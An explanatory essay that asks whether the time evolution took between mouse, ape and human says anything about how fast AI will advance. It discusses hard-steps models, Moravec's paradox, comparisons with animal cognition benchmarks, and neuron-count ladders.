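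Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth, so the existence of bats is good evidence that it isn't. Suppose, as Shulman and Bostrom do, that we think sonar is equally likely to have evolved on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, and so finding it on Earth doesn't change the odds that it is easy to evolve.

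The selection effect guarantees that every necessary step happened here but doesn't fix when, so the dates still carry some information. The physicist Brandon Carter used them in 1983 to argue that intelligent life is rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) summarises his reasoning before criticising it. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to a star's lifetime, so the time evolution typically needs to produce observers could be far shorter or far longer than that lifetime, and would match it only by coincidence. If it were far shorter, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that it is far longer, which would mean that most planets never produce observers and the few that do tend to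 produce them late.

### Hanson's locks

*The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) illustrates the effect on durations with an example. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The first lock has one ten-number dial and each later lock has one more, so each takes ten times as long on average as the one before. Opening all five would take 111 hours on average, and only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds within the hour. Suppose we hear only about those successes.

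| Lock | Average time with no limit (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The two easiest locks took about as long as they usually do, roughly half a minute and four and a half minutes. The other three took 12 to 14 minutes each, although the last is a hundred times harder than the third. Shulman and Bostrom add that if one of the locks normally took a million years, its average time in successful attempts would still be about 12 to 18 minutes. We could therefore use the times from successful attempts to work out the difficulty of the easy locks, but not of the hard ones.

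### How far apart hard steps should be

In evolution, the hour corresponds to the period in which a planet can support life. A *hard step* is an evolutionary innovation whose expected waiting time is longer than that period, so most planets never complete it.

Suppose that evolution had to complete n hard steps in order, and that it completed all of them within a window of length T. Each step was very unlikely at any given moment, so no part of the window was more favourable than another. The completion times then behave like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T, with the leftmost point marking the first step, the next one the second step, and so on. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, counting the time left over at the end, and on average these gaps are equal:

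expected gap = T/(n + 1)

The first gap is longer than some length g only if all n points land beyond g, which has a probability of (1 − g/T)^n. Every other gap has the same distribution, so for any given gap:

chance that the gap is shorter than g = 1 − (1 − g/T)^n

Carter proved that hard steps of equal difficulty have similar gaps between them. Hanson (*Must Early Life Be Easy?*, 1998) found by simulation that this is roughly true of hard steps of unequal difficulty too.

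Shulman and Bostrom take T to be about 5.5 billion years. With five hard steps, the expected gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years. A given gap has about a 0.5% chance of being shorter than 6 million years, the time since the chimpanzee split, and about an 8% chance of being shorter than 90 million years, slightly more than the oldest plausible date for the mouse split.

Nobody knows how many hard steps there were. Carter first suggested one or two, when scientists expected Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years. Climate models have since cut the remaining time to about one billion years, which favours more steps because a larger number usually leaves less time at the end. Watson (2008) gives four as a best guess, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) suggests five or six. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21%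 of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. All seven steps would have to fall in the first 80% of the habitable period, and 0.8 to the power of seven is 0.21. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, cite an analysis in which as many as twelve steps remain statistically acceptable.

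| Hard steps | Expected gap (billion years) | Chance of a gap under 6 million years | Chance of a gap under 90 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 1.3% | 18% |

### Hard steps between mouse and human

If two hard steps had happened since the chimpanzee split, they would be less than six million years apart. The table shows that this is very unlikely for any plausible number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Shulman also says in his slides that more than one since the first primates is unlikely. There has probably been at most one since the mouse split too, but this is less certain, because the chance of two hard steps that close together is 8% with five steps overall.

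One recent hard step is easier to accept than two, because the last hard step may be the one that produced observers. If so, people would start asking about evolution soon after that step, and it would be recent to them whenever it happened.

*Two Types of Future Filters*, a blog post, goes further and argues that there has probably been no hard step in the last half billion years. Its first reason is that Earth can support life for about 1.5 billion more years, and gaps between hard steps should be about that long. But the time remaining doesn't show when the last hard step happened. If that step produced humans, it ended recently, however much time is left. The post's better reason is that brains have tended to get bigger fairly steadily for half a billion years, which would be odd if each increase needed a rare accident.

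If there was no hard step between mouse and human, the intervals resemble the times of the first two locks. Each is roughly how long evolution would usually need under the same selection pressure, so it is evidence of ordinary difficulty. A single hard step between mouse and monkey would make that interval a poor guide, but one between ape and human would be worse for the forecast, because the ten months calculated for AI's last stage depend on those six million years being typical.

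Whether six million years is short enough to rule out a hard step depends on when the step first became possible. Suppose only an animal that already had an ape's abilities could take the last step, and the first such animal lived about six million years ago. The step could then have happened at any time in the next 1.1 billion years. If it was hard, it was equally likely to happen at any point in that period, so the chance of its happening in the first six million years was about 0.5%. On that assumption, the last step was probably not hard. But if Earth had only 100 million habitable years left at that point, the chance would have been nearly 6%, which is much weaker evidence against a hard step.

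Many earlier animals, such as monkeys, other mammals or large-brained birds, might instead have been able to take the last step. The wait for it would then have begun long before the chimpanzee split, and the six million years would measure only how recently our line branched from its nearest living relatives. The step could be extremely hard and still have happened in that interval.

Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that certain steps toward intelligent life were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps and used their dates to estimate the expected time for each. The steps in their fullest model were the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. The team started with possible waiting times ranging from the doubling time of bacteria to ten billion billion years, and gave each order of magnitude the same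 probability.

The dates ruled out expected times much shorter than the observed ones. A step that took a billion years is very unlikely to have had an expected time of 100 million. But the dates did almost nothing to rule out expected times that were much too long, because observers would see the step completed within the window anyway. With three or four steps, about 99% of the probability went to rates at which a planet like Earth would have less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. That figure depends heavily on the longest expected time the researchers allowed at the start, since the dates can't distinguish a slow step from an extremely slow one.

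Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version in which intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, 340 million years ago, and those vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose. They still found a probability of more than 60% that the rates gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. By contrast, they calculate that evidence of life within five million years of Earth becoming habitable would show that the origin of life isn't extremely rare. So a wait of a few million years would be strong evidence that a step was not hard, but a wait of a few hundred million years would not. The last interval, from ape to human, counts as a wait of a few million years only if that step really required an ape.

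Octopuses and crows provide evidence about the earlier part of the stretch. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom point out that both lines evolved complex learning and tool use separately from ours. Our existence required luck only on our own line, so it doesn't explain these successes. The step from a simple nervous system to a clever animal was therefore probably not hard, and our ancestors probably took close to the typical time to make it.

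This evidence has gaps. The wormlike ancestor may already have had some rare feature that made later brains possible, and a crow's brain may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence. No other animal has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche of dominant tool user. The evidence from crows and octopuses therefore supports the intervals up to the ape level but not the last one, which matters most for takeoff.

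Shulman argues that if the hard steps all came early, perhaps in a type of nervous system that happened to scale well, then human-level AI might follow chimpanzee-level or even mouse-level AI with little warning. He also considers it a major possibility that there was a hard step between monkeys and humans. In that case, the fossil record gives no such reason to expect human-level AI to follow quickly.

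### The assumptions

The calculation relies on seven assumptions:

1. Evolution had to complete the hard steps in a fixed order, each needing the one before.
2. Once a step became possible, its chance of happening stayed the same from year to year.
3. The expected wait for each hard step was much longer than the window.
4. The easy steps in between took up a negligible part of the window.
5. Life never lost a hard step it had completed.
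6. The window is about 5.5 billion years long, and evolution doesn't affect when it closes.
7. The fact that we exist is not in itself evidence that intelligence evolves often.

Some of these matter little for the mouse-to-human stretch. Shulman and Bostrom note that the limit on the number of hard steps becomes stricter if some of them could happen in any order. The length of the window also makes little difference. If it were 4.5 billion years, meaning that Earth was about to become uninhabitable, the chance of a gap under 90 million years would rise only from 8% to 10%.

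The assumption that steps are permanent is more doubtful. An asteroid could wipe out every species that carries an innovation, and evolution would have to repeat that step. Planets that complete all the steps would tend to be ones where each step came soon after the last, before a disaster could undo it. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include such setbacks. With them, hard steps could lie closer together than the formula allows, and two might occur within a short period. Shulman and Bostrom accept this but think the effect is modest at plausible rates of disaster, because a longer history also gives more chances to complete the steps.

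Some kinds of luck don't affect the dates of evolutionary events. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve takes over every niche, and only a rare type can evolve into a human brain. Planets with the wrong type never produce human brains, while evolution on planets with the right type continues at a normal pace. Their histories would make human intelligence look easy to evolve, even if such planets were rare.

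The last assumption is philosophical and follows from the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which we reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of our kind. A rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, adds that our existence favours theories on which many observers exist. Anyone who accepts this principle should think that intelligence evolves fairly easily, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that it rules out extremely slow steps. The evolutionary intervals would then be more trustworthy. But many people hesitate to rely on the principle, because it also implies that we should be nearly certain the universe contains infinitely many observers if we start by giving that idea any probability at all.

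Mills and colleagues reject the assumption of a constant chance per year, and argue that there may have been no hard steps. The five common candidates they consider are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason to think these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving fossils, or the first species to succeed may have filled the available niches and kept others from repeating it.

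The five candidates are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, which Mills and colleagues admit looks like support for hard steps. But the gaps may be too even. Hanson calculated that gaps between hard steps should have a standard deviation of at least 76% of their average, and for the five candidates it is between a quarter and a half of the average. With only five events, this could be chance, but researchers may also have favoured evenly spaced candidates.

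Mills and colleagues explain the long delays by changes in the environment. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere became reliably rich enough only about 400 million years ago. Humans could not have lived on Earth during the first 91% of its history, however easy they were to evolve. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not as a disproof of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that any alternative to their model must also explain why the earlier steps took so long. They had also tested the effect of a late rise in oxygen, and it didn't overturn their result.

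If Mills and colleagues are right, an interval may be long because the right conditions took a long time to arrive. Oxygen can't have caused such a delay between mouse and human, since it approached modern levels more than 300 million years before the mouse split. Another condition may have caused one, such as the room that opened up for mammals after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. But even if evolution made no progress towards human intelligence between the mouse split and that extinction, the estimate for AI's last stage would rise only from ten months to twelve, as it does with the younger date for the mouse split.

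## Whether what took evolution long is hard for engineers

The second claim in the inference is that the steps that took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers, even though engineers can avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec made the classic arguments for this claim in the 1980s, when computers could solve logic puzzles but could barely steer a robot across a room.

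### Brooks's chronology

Most AI researchers at the time wrote programs that manipulated symbols. In one standard exercise, a program started from a description of a room that listed boxes, bananas and what was above what, and worked out how a monkey could reach the bananas. Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, thought the hard part was looking at the room and writing the description, which a person had already done.

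He made the case in *Intelligence Without Representation*, submitted in 1987 and published in 1991, and again in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). In both papers, he argues from how long each stage of evolution took. The dates below come from the 1990 paper, and the last column shows the share of the time from the first cells to the present that had passed by each date.

| Event | Brooks's date | Share of time already passed |
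|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion years ago | 0% |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 84% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| Primates | 120 million | 97% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 99.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.93% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 99.9995% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | 99.9999% |
| "Expert" knowledge | a few hundred | over 99.9999% |

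Some of these dates are wrong. Some copies of Brooks's argument date agriculture to 19,000 years ago, but archaeologists usually put it at about 12,000. His date for primates is also too old, since their lineage split from that of mice only about 80 million years ago. Correcting both dates would not change the pattern.

Evolution spent far longer on moving and sensing than on problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason. Brooks inferred that moving and sensing are much harder, and that the other abilities are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

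Most of the 3.5 billion years has little to do with moving or sensing, though. There were no fish or walking animals for the first 84% of the period, when traits such as photosynthesis and complex cells evolved. A fairer count would start with the first vertebrates. Humans in Brooks's sense have existed for less than half a percent of the time since then, so the imbalance remains.

Brooks also considered another explanation for these dates, that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged. If so, AI researchers could skip the slow early part and start with symbols. He countered that robots built around symbols performed worse than robots built around sensing and acting. He argued that unless a robot's symbols are connected to the physical world, they won't match what its sensors detect and its motors can do.

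He instead built complete, simple creatures and added abilities in layers. His first robot, Allen, sat in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurried away, because its lowest layer kept it clear of obstacles. A second layer gave it a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third made it look for distant places and head towards them. Two later robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars whose whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, yet they could follow a moving object without hitting it.

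These tiny programs show that "hard" can mean either needing a lot of computing or having a design that is difficult to find. In a 1997 conversation quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks remarked that an insect flies and navigates with a hundred thousand neurons. A brain that small can't be doing much computing. If flight was hard for evolution, the hard part was finding the design, and engineers avoid much of that difficulty if they find a design another way or copy the insect's.

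### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's version appeared in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he also predicted when computers would match the brain's processing power. He observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers now call this *Moravec's paradox*.

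His explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we have not yet mastered it. He thought that reasoning seems harder to us than seeing or walking only because we are so much worse at it.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives a reason not to take the stored experience literally. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. Genes can't specify a brain's contents in that detail, but they can specify its general layout, its instincts and the way it learns. Most of what evolution improved over those years must therefore have been a design for learning.

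Moravec claimed that abstract reasoning isn't intrinsically difficult, and that it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. The two claims have different consequences for AI. If only the first is true, a machine could be a good mathematician long before it can walk. If the second is true, a machine that lacks an animal's knowledge of the world should reason badly outside narrow puzzles, however much its makers train it to reason. Brooks was committed to the second claim, since he thought symbols were of little use without a body.

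### Squirrels and artificial beavers

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, holds a similar view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he thought understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface".

Patel objected that no squirrel goes to the Moon. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so people have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed but regarded imitation as a small addition to the trial-and-error learning and prediction that humans share with other animals.

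He repeated the position in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), saying that humans and other animals differ only in degree. When a host pointed out that squirrels can't prove theorems, he replied that proving theorems and playing chess come fairly easily to computers, while moving and seeing are hard for them.

Sutton was talking about *understanding* intelligence, not about how long each part takes to build. His main complaint about language models is that they don't keep learning from experience as a squirrel does, because their internal settings stay fixed while people use them. He could be right about that even if evolutionary time is a poor guide to engineering difficulty.

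Zador, Escola and colleagues make the claim about engineering explicitly in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). The 27 authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, quote Moravec and infer that most of the work of building general AI is matching the perception and movement of animals, after which the step to human-level intelligence "would be considerably smaller".

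Zador and colleagues propose an *embodied Turing test*. In Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour can't be told from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The proposed tests run from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates, so the waypoints become stages in a research plan.

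They support the plan with another argument from evolutionary speed. When animals move into a new environment, they quickly evolve the skills they need there, which suggests that the difficult shared core was already in place. Engineers who had reproduced one species might therefore find it easy to adapt the system to match other species, even humans.

### What the view predicts

Taken together, these arguments make two predictions:

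1. Machines should acquire evolutionarily old skills late and recent skills early.
2. Once machines have the old skills, the rest should follow quickly.

Moravec's work predicts that machines will acquire evolutionarily recent skills early, while Brooks and Zador and colleagues predict that recent skills will follow the old ones. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because if the first is right, few recent skills remain to follow the old ones. A defender of both could reply that only narrow forms of recent skills, such as playing checkers, come early, while open-ended reasoning has to wait for the old foundation. We can therefore test both predictions against the order in which machines reached fluent language, advanced mathematics and animal-like competence in the physical world.

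### How machines have done at the old skills

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but as Erdil notes, they took until the 2010s to match people at outlining each cat in a photograph. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, when researchers trained neural networks with many layers on graphics chips. But recognising objects is only part of sight. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of simple visual tests that leading models failed. The researchers suspect that the models lose detail by converting images into something like words.

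Four-legged robots could cross rough ground by about 2020. That year, Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Animals don't drive, but driving, like much animal movement, requires sensing and moving among others who behave unpredictably. Robots have had more trouble using hands. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had built an effective system that could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, set up the pieces and move them during a game, though they found recent progress encouraging. Developers have also begun using language models to control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill with language transfers to movement by having several models control a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, among other bodies.

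Tests adapted from animal experiments allow a more direct comparison. Animal-AI is a simulated arena in which an agent collects coloured balls that stand in for food, while avoiding hazards and working around walls, ramps and tunnels. Its 900 tasks fall into ten levels. The first covers fetching visible food, the eighth covers remembering objects that have gone out of sight, and the tenth covers using tools. More than 60 entrants competed on these tasks in 2019.

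In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three leading language models 40 of the tasks, which 59 children aged six to ten had already attempted. The models received images of the arena and wrote short commands to move or turn. They solved some tasks in the two easiest levels but almost none in the harder ones. The children did better at every level, and the models never beat the ten best entries from 2019. Including a worked example in the instructions made no notable difference overall.

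Some of the failures came from the controls. A model saw only one new image after each set of commands, so if it turned around it could miss food lying to one side. It could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, a limit the children and the earlier competitors didn't face. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the reasoning some tasks were meant to measure.

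*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns against concluding too quickly that a system lacks an ability. In its example, the design of some early experiments obscured dogs' understanding that hidden objects still exist. Language models can likewise look bad at arithmetic because they process text in chunks that don't line up with digits.

Models have also done poorly on similar tests since then. In 2025, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* reported that leading models performed near chance on several classic animal tests of spatial ability. *CheeseBench* (2026) converts published rodent experiments into tasks where a model learns only from rewards. Even the best model scored well below typical rodents, though the test covered only freely downloadable models. Scores again depended heavily on the method, ranging from 20% to 57% across interfaces.

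A low score on such tests can also go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. The games draw on abilities such as tracking hidden objects and recognising causes, and humans can solve every game. The Decoder reported that AI systems were scoring zero. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% for that model on the standard set-up.

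### The order of arrival

Machines have meanwhile acquired several abilities that humans have and other animals lack. By about 2023, language models could hold fluent, open-ended conversations. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI reported that its AI solved all twelve problems from that year's world finals of the main university programming contest.

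The table lists these dates next to the rough age of each ability. An ability counts as matched when machines performed about as well as people or animals on a demanding version of it, even if the machines were still weak at other versions. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) dates distinctively human thinking to the last few hundred thousand years, and the table uses a similar age for language.

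| Ability | Rough age | When machines first matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating | over 500 million years | about 2020 (driverless taxis on mapped streets) |
| Seeing objects | over 500 million years | about 2015 (naming objects in photographs) |
| Learning from few examples | over 500 million years, in simple forms | partly, but without lasting learning during use |
| Walking | about 340 million years | about 2020 (four-legged robots on rough ground) |
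| Handling objects with hands | up to 80 million years | not yet for everyday objects in unfamiliar places |
| Language | a few hundred thousand years | about 2023 |
| Mathematics | about 5,000 years | 2025 (olympiad problems) |
| Programming | under 100 years | 2025 (contest problems) |

Moravec's explanation predicts that machines will usually gain the evolutionarily younger of two abilities first. We can check this by comparing the abilities in pairs. In 25 of the 28 pairs, one ability is clearly older than the other. If we count the two unfinished abilities as still to come, the older one arrived first in 15 of those pairs and the younger one in seven, with three ties, which is the reverse of the prediction.

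However, the count depends heavily on the standard. If seeing, walking and navigating count only when a machine does them as well as an animal in any surroundings, no machine had clearly achieved them by 2026. Machines then acquired the younger ability first in 15 pairs and the older first in two, with eight ties, and Moravec looks right. If the other skills keep their original standard but mathematics means arithmetic, its date moves back to the 1950s, and the younger ability comes first in 11 pairs and the older in 12. Either way, eight abilities are too few for a firm conclusion.

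The second claim says that difficulty for engineers is *proportional* to evolutionary time, so it requires more than abilities arriving in the same order. On the dates in the table, machines took about eight years to get from naming objects to fluent language and another two to reach olympiad mathematics, a ratio of four to one. The matching stretches of history are roughly 500 million years and a few hundred thousand years, a ratio of more than a thousand to one. No reasonable adjustment to the dates would make those ratios agree.

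### Whether researchers chose the examples to fit

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of predictions about superhuman AI, argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), published on the site AI as Normal Technology, he imagines plotting every task by how hard it is for people and how hard it is for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts.

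AI researchers are not interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. They work on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, because they know a solution exists, and on tasks such as web search, where machines far outdo people and the results are useful. In that selection, tasks that are easier for people are harder for machines. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, likewise attributes the apparent pattern to which examples come to mind.

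This is a strong objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, but a weaker one to the evolutionary explanation, which concerns skills that natural selection improved. People were never selected for predicting stock prices, so that example is irrelevant to whether old, heavily selected skills are harder to build than new ones.

The best defence is Erdil's, which appeared about a year before Narayanan's essay. Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation is inadequate because a skill's age alone doesn't make it hard to reproduce. Communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In his version, a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old and has been under strong selection pressure. Selection for communication was weak until human culture began to develop, because a good communicator gains little when others communicate poorly.

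He also suggests a way to measure how much evolution has improved a skill. If selection has refined it heavily, people should differ little in how well they do it. Genetic differences don't make anyone's metabolism ten times more efficient than other people's, but someone's mathematical research might well be ten times more productive. So a large gap between the average person and the best, after equal practice, suggests that machines will acquire the skill early. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses the same idea to estimate which tasks in American jobs AI could automate.

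The measure is imperfect, and Erdil offers it as one signal among several. People may also differ little because a task has a maximum score that most of them reach, as when nearly everyone identifies a cat correctly.

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and some kinds of art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The mathematics and programming results of 2025 fit that prediction, so Narayanan's claim that the idea has no predictive power is too strong. But language models were already improving fast at mathematics and code in 2024, and anyone extending that trend would have made a similar forecast without considering evolution.

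Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. The programs Moravec praised in 1988 included STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. They worked only in small worlds with fixed rules, because open-ended reasoning relies on common sense, which is supposed to be one of the old, hard skills. If Narayanan is right, machines acquired only a narrow kind of reasoning early on, which would explain why open-ended conversation came decades after the chess programs.

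### Language without a mouse stage

Language models are harder to reconcile with Brooks's view than with Moravec's. They learned to converse, program and solve olympiad problems without a body. No robot progressed from insect-like reflexes to conversation by the route Brooks recommended. Instead, language models have given robotics some help, and researchers now use them to plan robots' actions.

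Someone who thinks language needs an animal foundation can argue that language models got theirs from people. Sutton says the models mimic people, who do have a model of the world. If people's writing contains much of what they learned by seeing and moving, a system trained on it could pick up that knowledge. This would explain how language came first in AI, but it would also mean engineers could skip the stage Brooks thought was unavoidable.

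Another answer is that models still have trouble because they lack basic abilities. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) reports that GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children can't do until they are at least six or seven. The same model failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children reportedly master from about age three. The paper attributes this to a missing link between simple and complex abilities, which making models bigger may not supply. This explanation should be treated with caution, because models later improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, which tests some equally basic abilities.

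Patel answered Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), arguing that imitation and learning from rewards are continuous and complementary. He thinks a model can start by imitating people's writing and then learn from its own attempts, so building animal abilities first is one of several options.

This makes the timetables in the opening example hard to apply. They depend on a date when AI reached the mouse level, but machines were solving olympiad problems before they could handle objects as well as an animal can. If reaching the mouse level means being able to live in an animal's body as well as a mouse does, AI still hadn't reached it in 2026, so nobody could use the time it took to get from mouse to monkey to estimate the time from monkey to human.

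### Age or data

Erdil's account also depends on how much training data machines can have compared with what a person sees in a lifetime. The amount of data is hard to separate from a skill's evolutionary age, because people write about the skills they learn consciously, such as mathematics and programming, which are recent. They write much less about how to balance or grip, because they do these things without knowing how.

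Video doesn't solve the problem because it shows how a body moves but not the signals that moved it. Sutton points out that nobody teaches a child by giving examples of how to twitch its muscles. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the AI company Oak Lab, adds that such examples would be wrong anyway, since the same movements of the mouth and tongue would produce a different sound in a different person. Robot bodies differ too, so data from one may not suit another.

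The most informative skills are those for which evolutionary age and the availability of data predict different levels of difficulty. Object recognition is very old, but photographs are plentiful and people can label them, and machines mastered it before they could hold a conversation. Managing a large organisation is very recent, but Erdil expects a severe shortage of data to hold AI back there. Narayanan makes a similar point about law, where nothing can instantly check millions of arguments the way a computer can check who won a game of chess. In these cases the availability of data or feedback predicts difficulty better than age does, although a few examples can't rule out a smaller effect of age.

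If movement is hard mainly because data is scarce, companies can pay to reduce the shortage. Sequoia Capital's hosts mentioned that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build the simulations and correct them whenever they differed from reality. That is expensive, but the cost depends on engineers and equipment and has no obvious connection to how long movement took to evolve.

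Computer vision has already gone through such a change. Narayanan recalls that people once cited it as a leading example of a skill machines couldn't acquire, and stopped after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but lacked the graphics chips to use them. Narayanan thinks that a similar breakthrough in robotics could come at any time, and that people who rely on Moravec's paradox to rule one out are falsely reassured.

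## Brain size and computing power as an alternative yardstick

Computer vision had to wait for faster chips, which suggests measuring the distance between animals in computing power instead of years. The number of neurons in a brain roughly indicates how much computing it can do, and the computing that developers use to train AI systems has grown at a fairly steady rate. The waypoints stay the same, but the ratio of two brains' computing power replaces the time evolution took to get from one to the other.

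Such ratios are usually given in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10 million neurons to 1 billion is a step of two orders of magnitude. If AI's computing power grows by a factor g every year, then:

years for a step = log₁₀(larger brain ÷ smaller brain) ÷ log₁₀(g)

This formula leaves out evolutionary time, so it isn't affected by weak selection pressure or by the possibility that evolution was unusually lucky on Earth. It instead assumes that an AI system with as much computing power as an animal's brain has roughly that animal's abilities, and that computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

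### Christiano's ladder

Paul Christiano described a ladder of this kind in a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He thinks people go wrong when they extrapolate AI progress from differences between humans. He would look at what evolution achieved with different amounts of computing power, from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans, with roughly one order of magnitude between neighbours. The difference between an insect and a lizard feels smaller to us than the difference between a monkey and a person, but on this ladder it is about two orders of magnitude rather than one.

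A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so the six steps between them average 0.8 orders of magnitude, but the steps are uneven. A medium-sized lizard has around 10 million neurons, about as many as a small fish, and a raven has about 2.2 billion, more than some monkeys.

Christiano imagines AI climbing the ladder steadily, from simple learning and control of a body to learning as well as a crow. Companies deploy the crow-level system as fast as they can, and a year later AI has taken over science from humans. This is faster than the rate he mentions for information technology, where costs halve every six to twelve months. At that rate, a single rung would take 1.7 to 3.3 years.

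Christiano expects the last stage to be short partly because he doubts science needs a human-sized brain. Computers play chess far better than people while doing less computing than an insect's brain, because a program, unlike a human brain, can be designed for chess. Science makes better use of our brains than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. A system with a crow's computing power that was designed for science might therefore beat human scientists. Christiano thinks technological progress would probably speed up dramatically with AI brains at least one order of magnitude smaller than ours, and possibly two or three.

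He concludes that AI will change the world before it reaches human level. Crow-level AI could run flexible robots in factories, in warehouses and on building sites, which he guesses make up 10% to 25% of the American economy. Human-level AI would then arrive in a world full of slightly weaker systems. He expects any jump in AI like the one from apes to humans to come well below human level, because developers select for useful reasoning from the start.

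### The steps in neurons

Neuron counts from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory make it possible to compare mouse, monkey and human brains numerically. The laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counts those, which is quicker than counting cells under a microscope region by region. By its counts, a mouse has about 71 million neurons, a macaque 6.4 billion and a human 86 billion.

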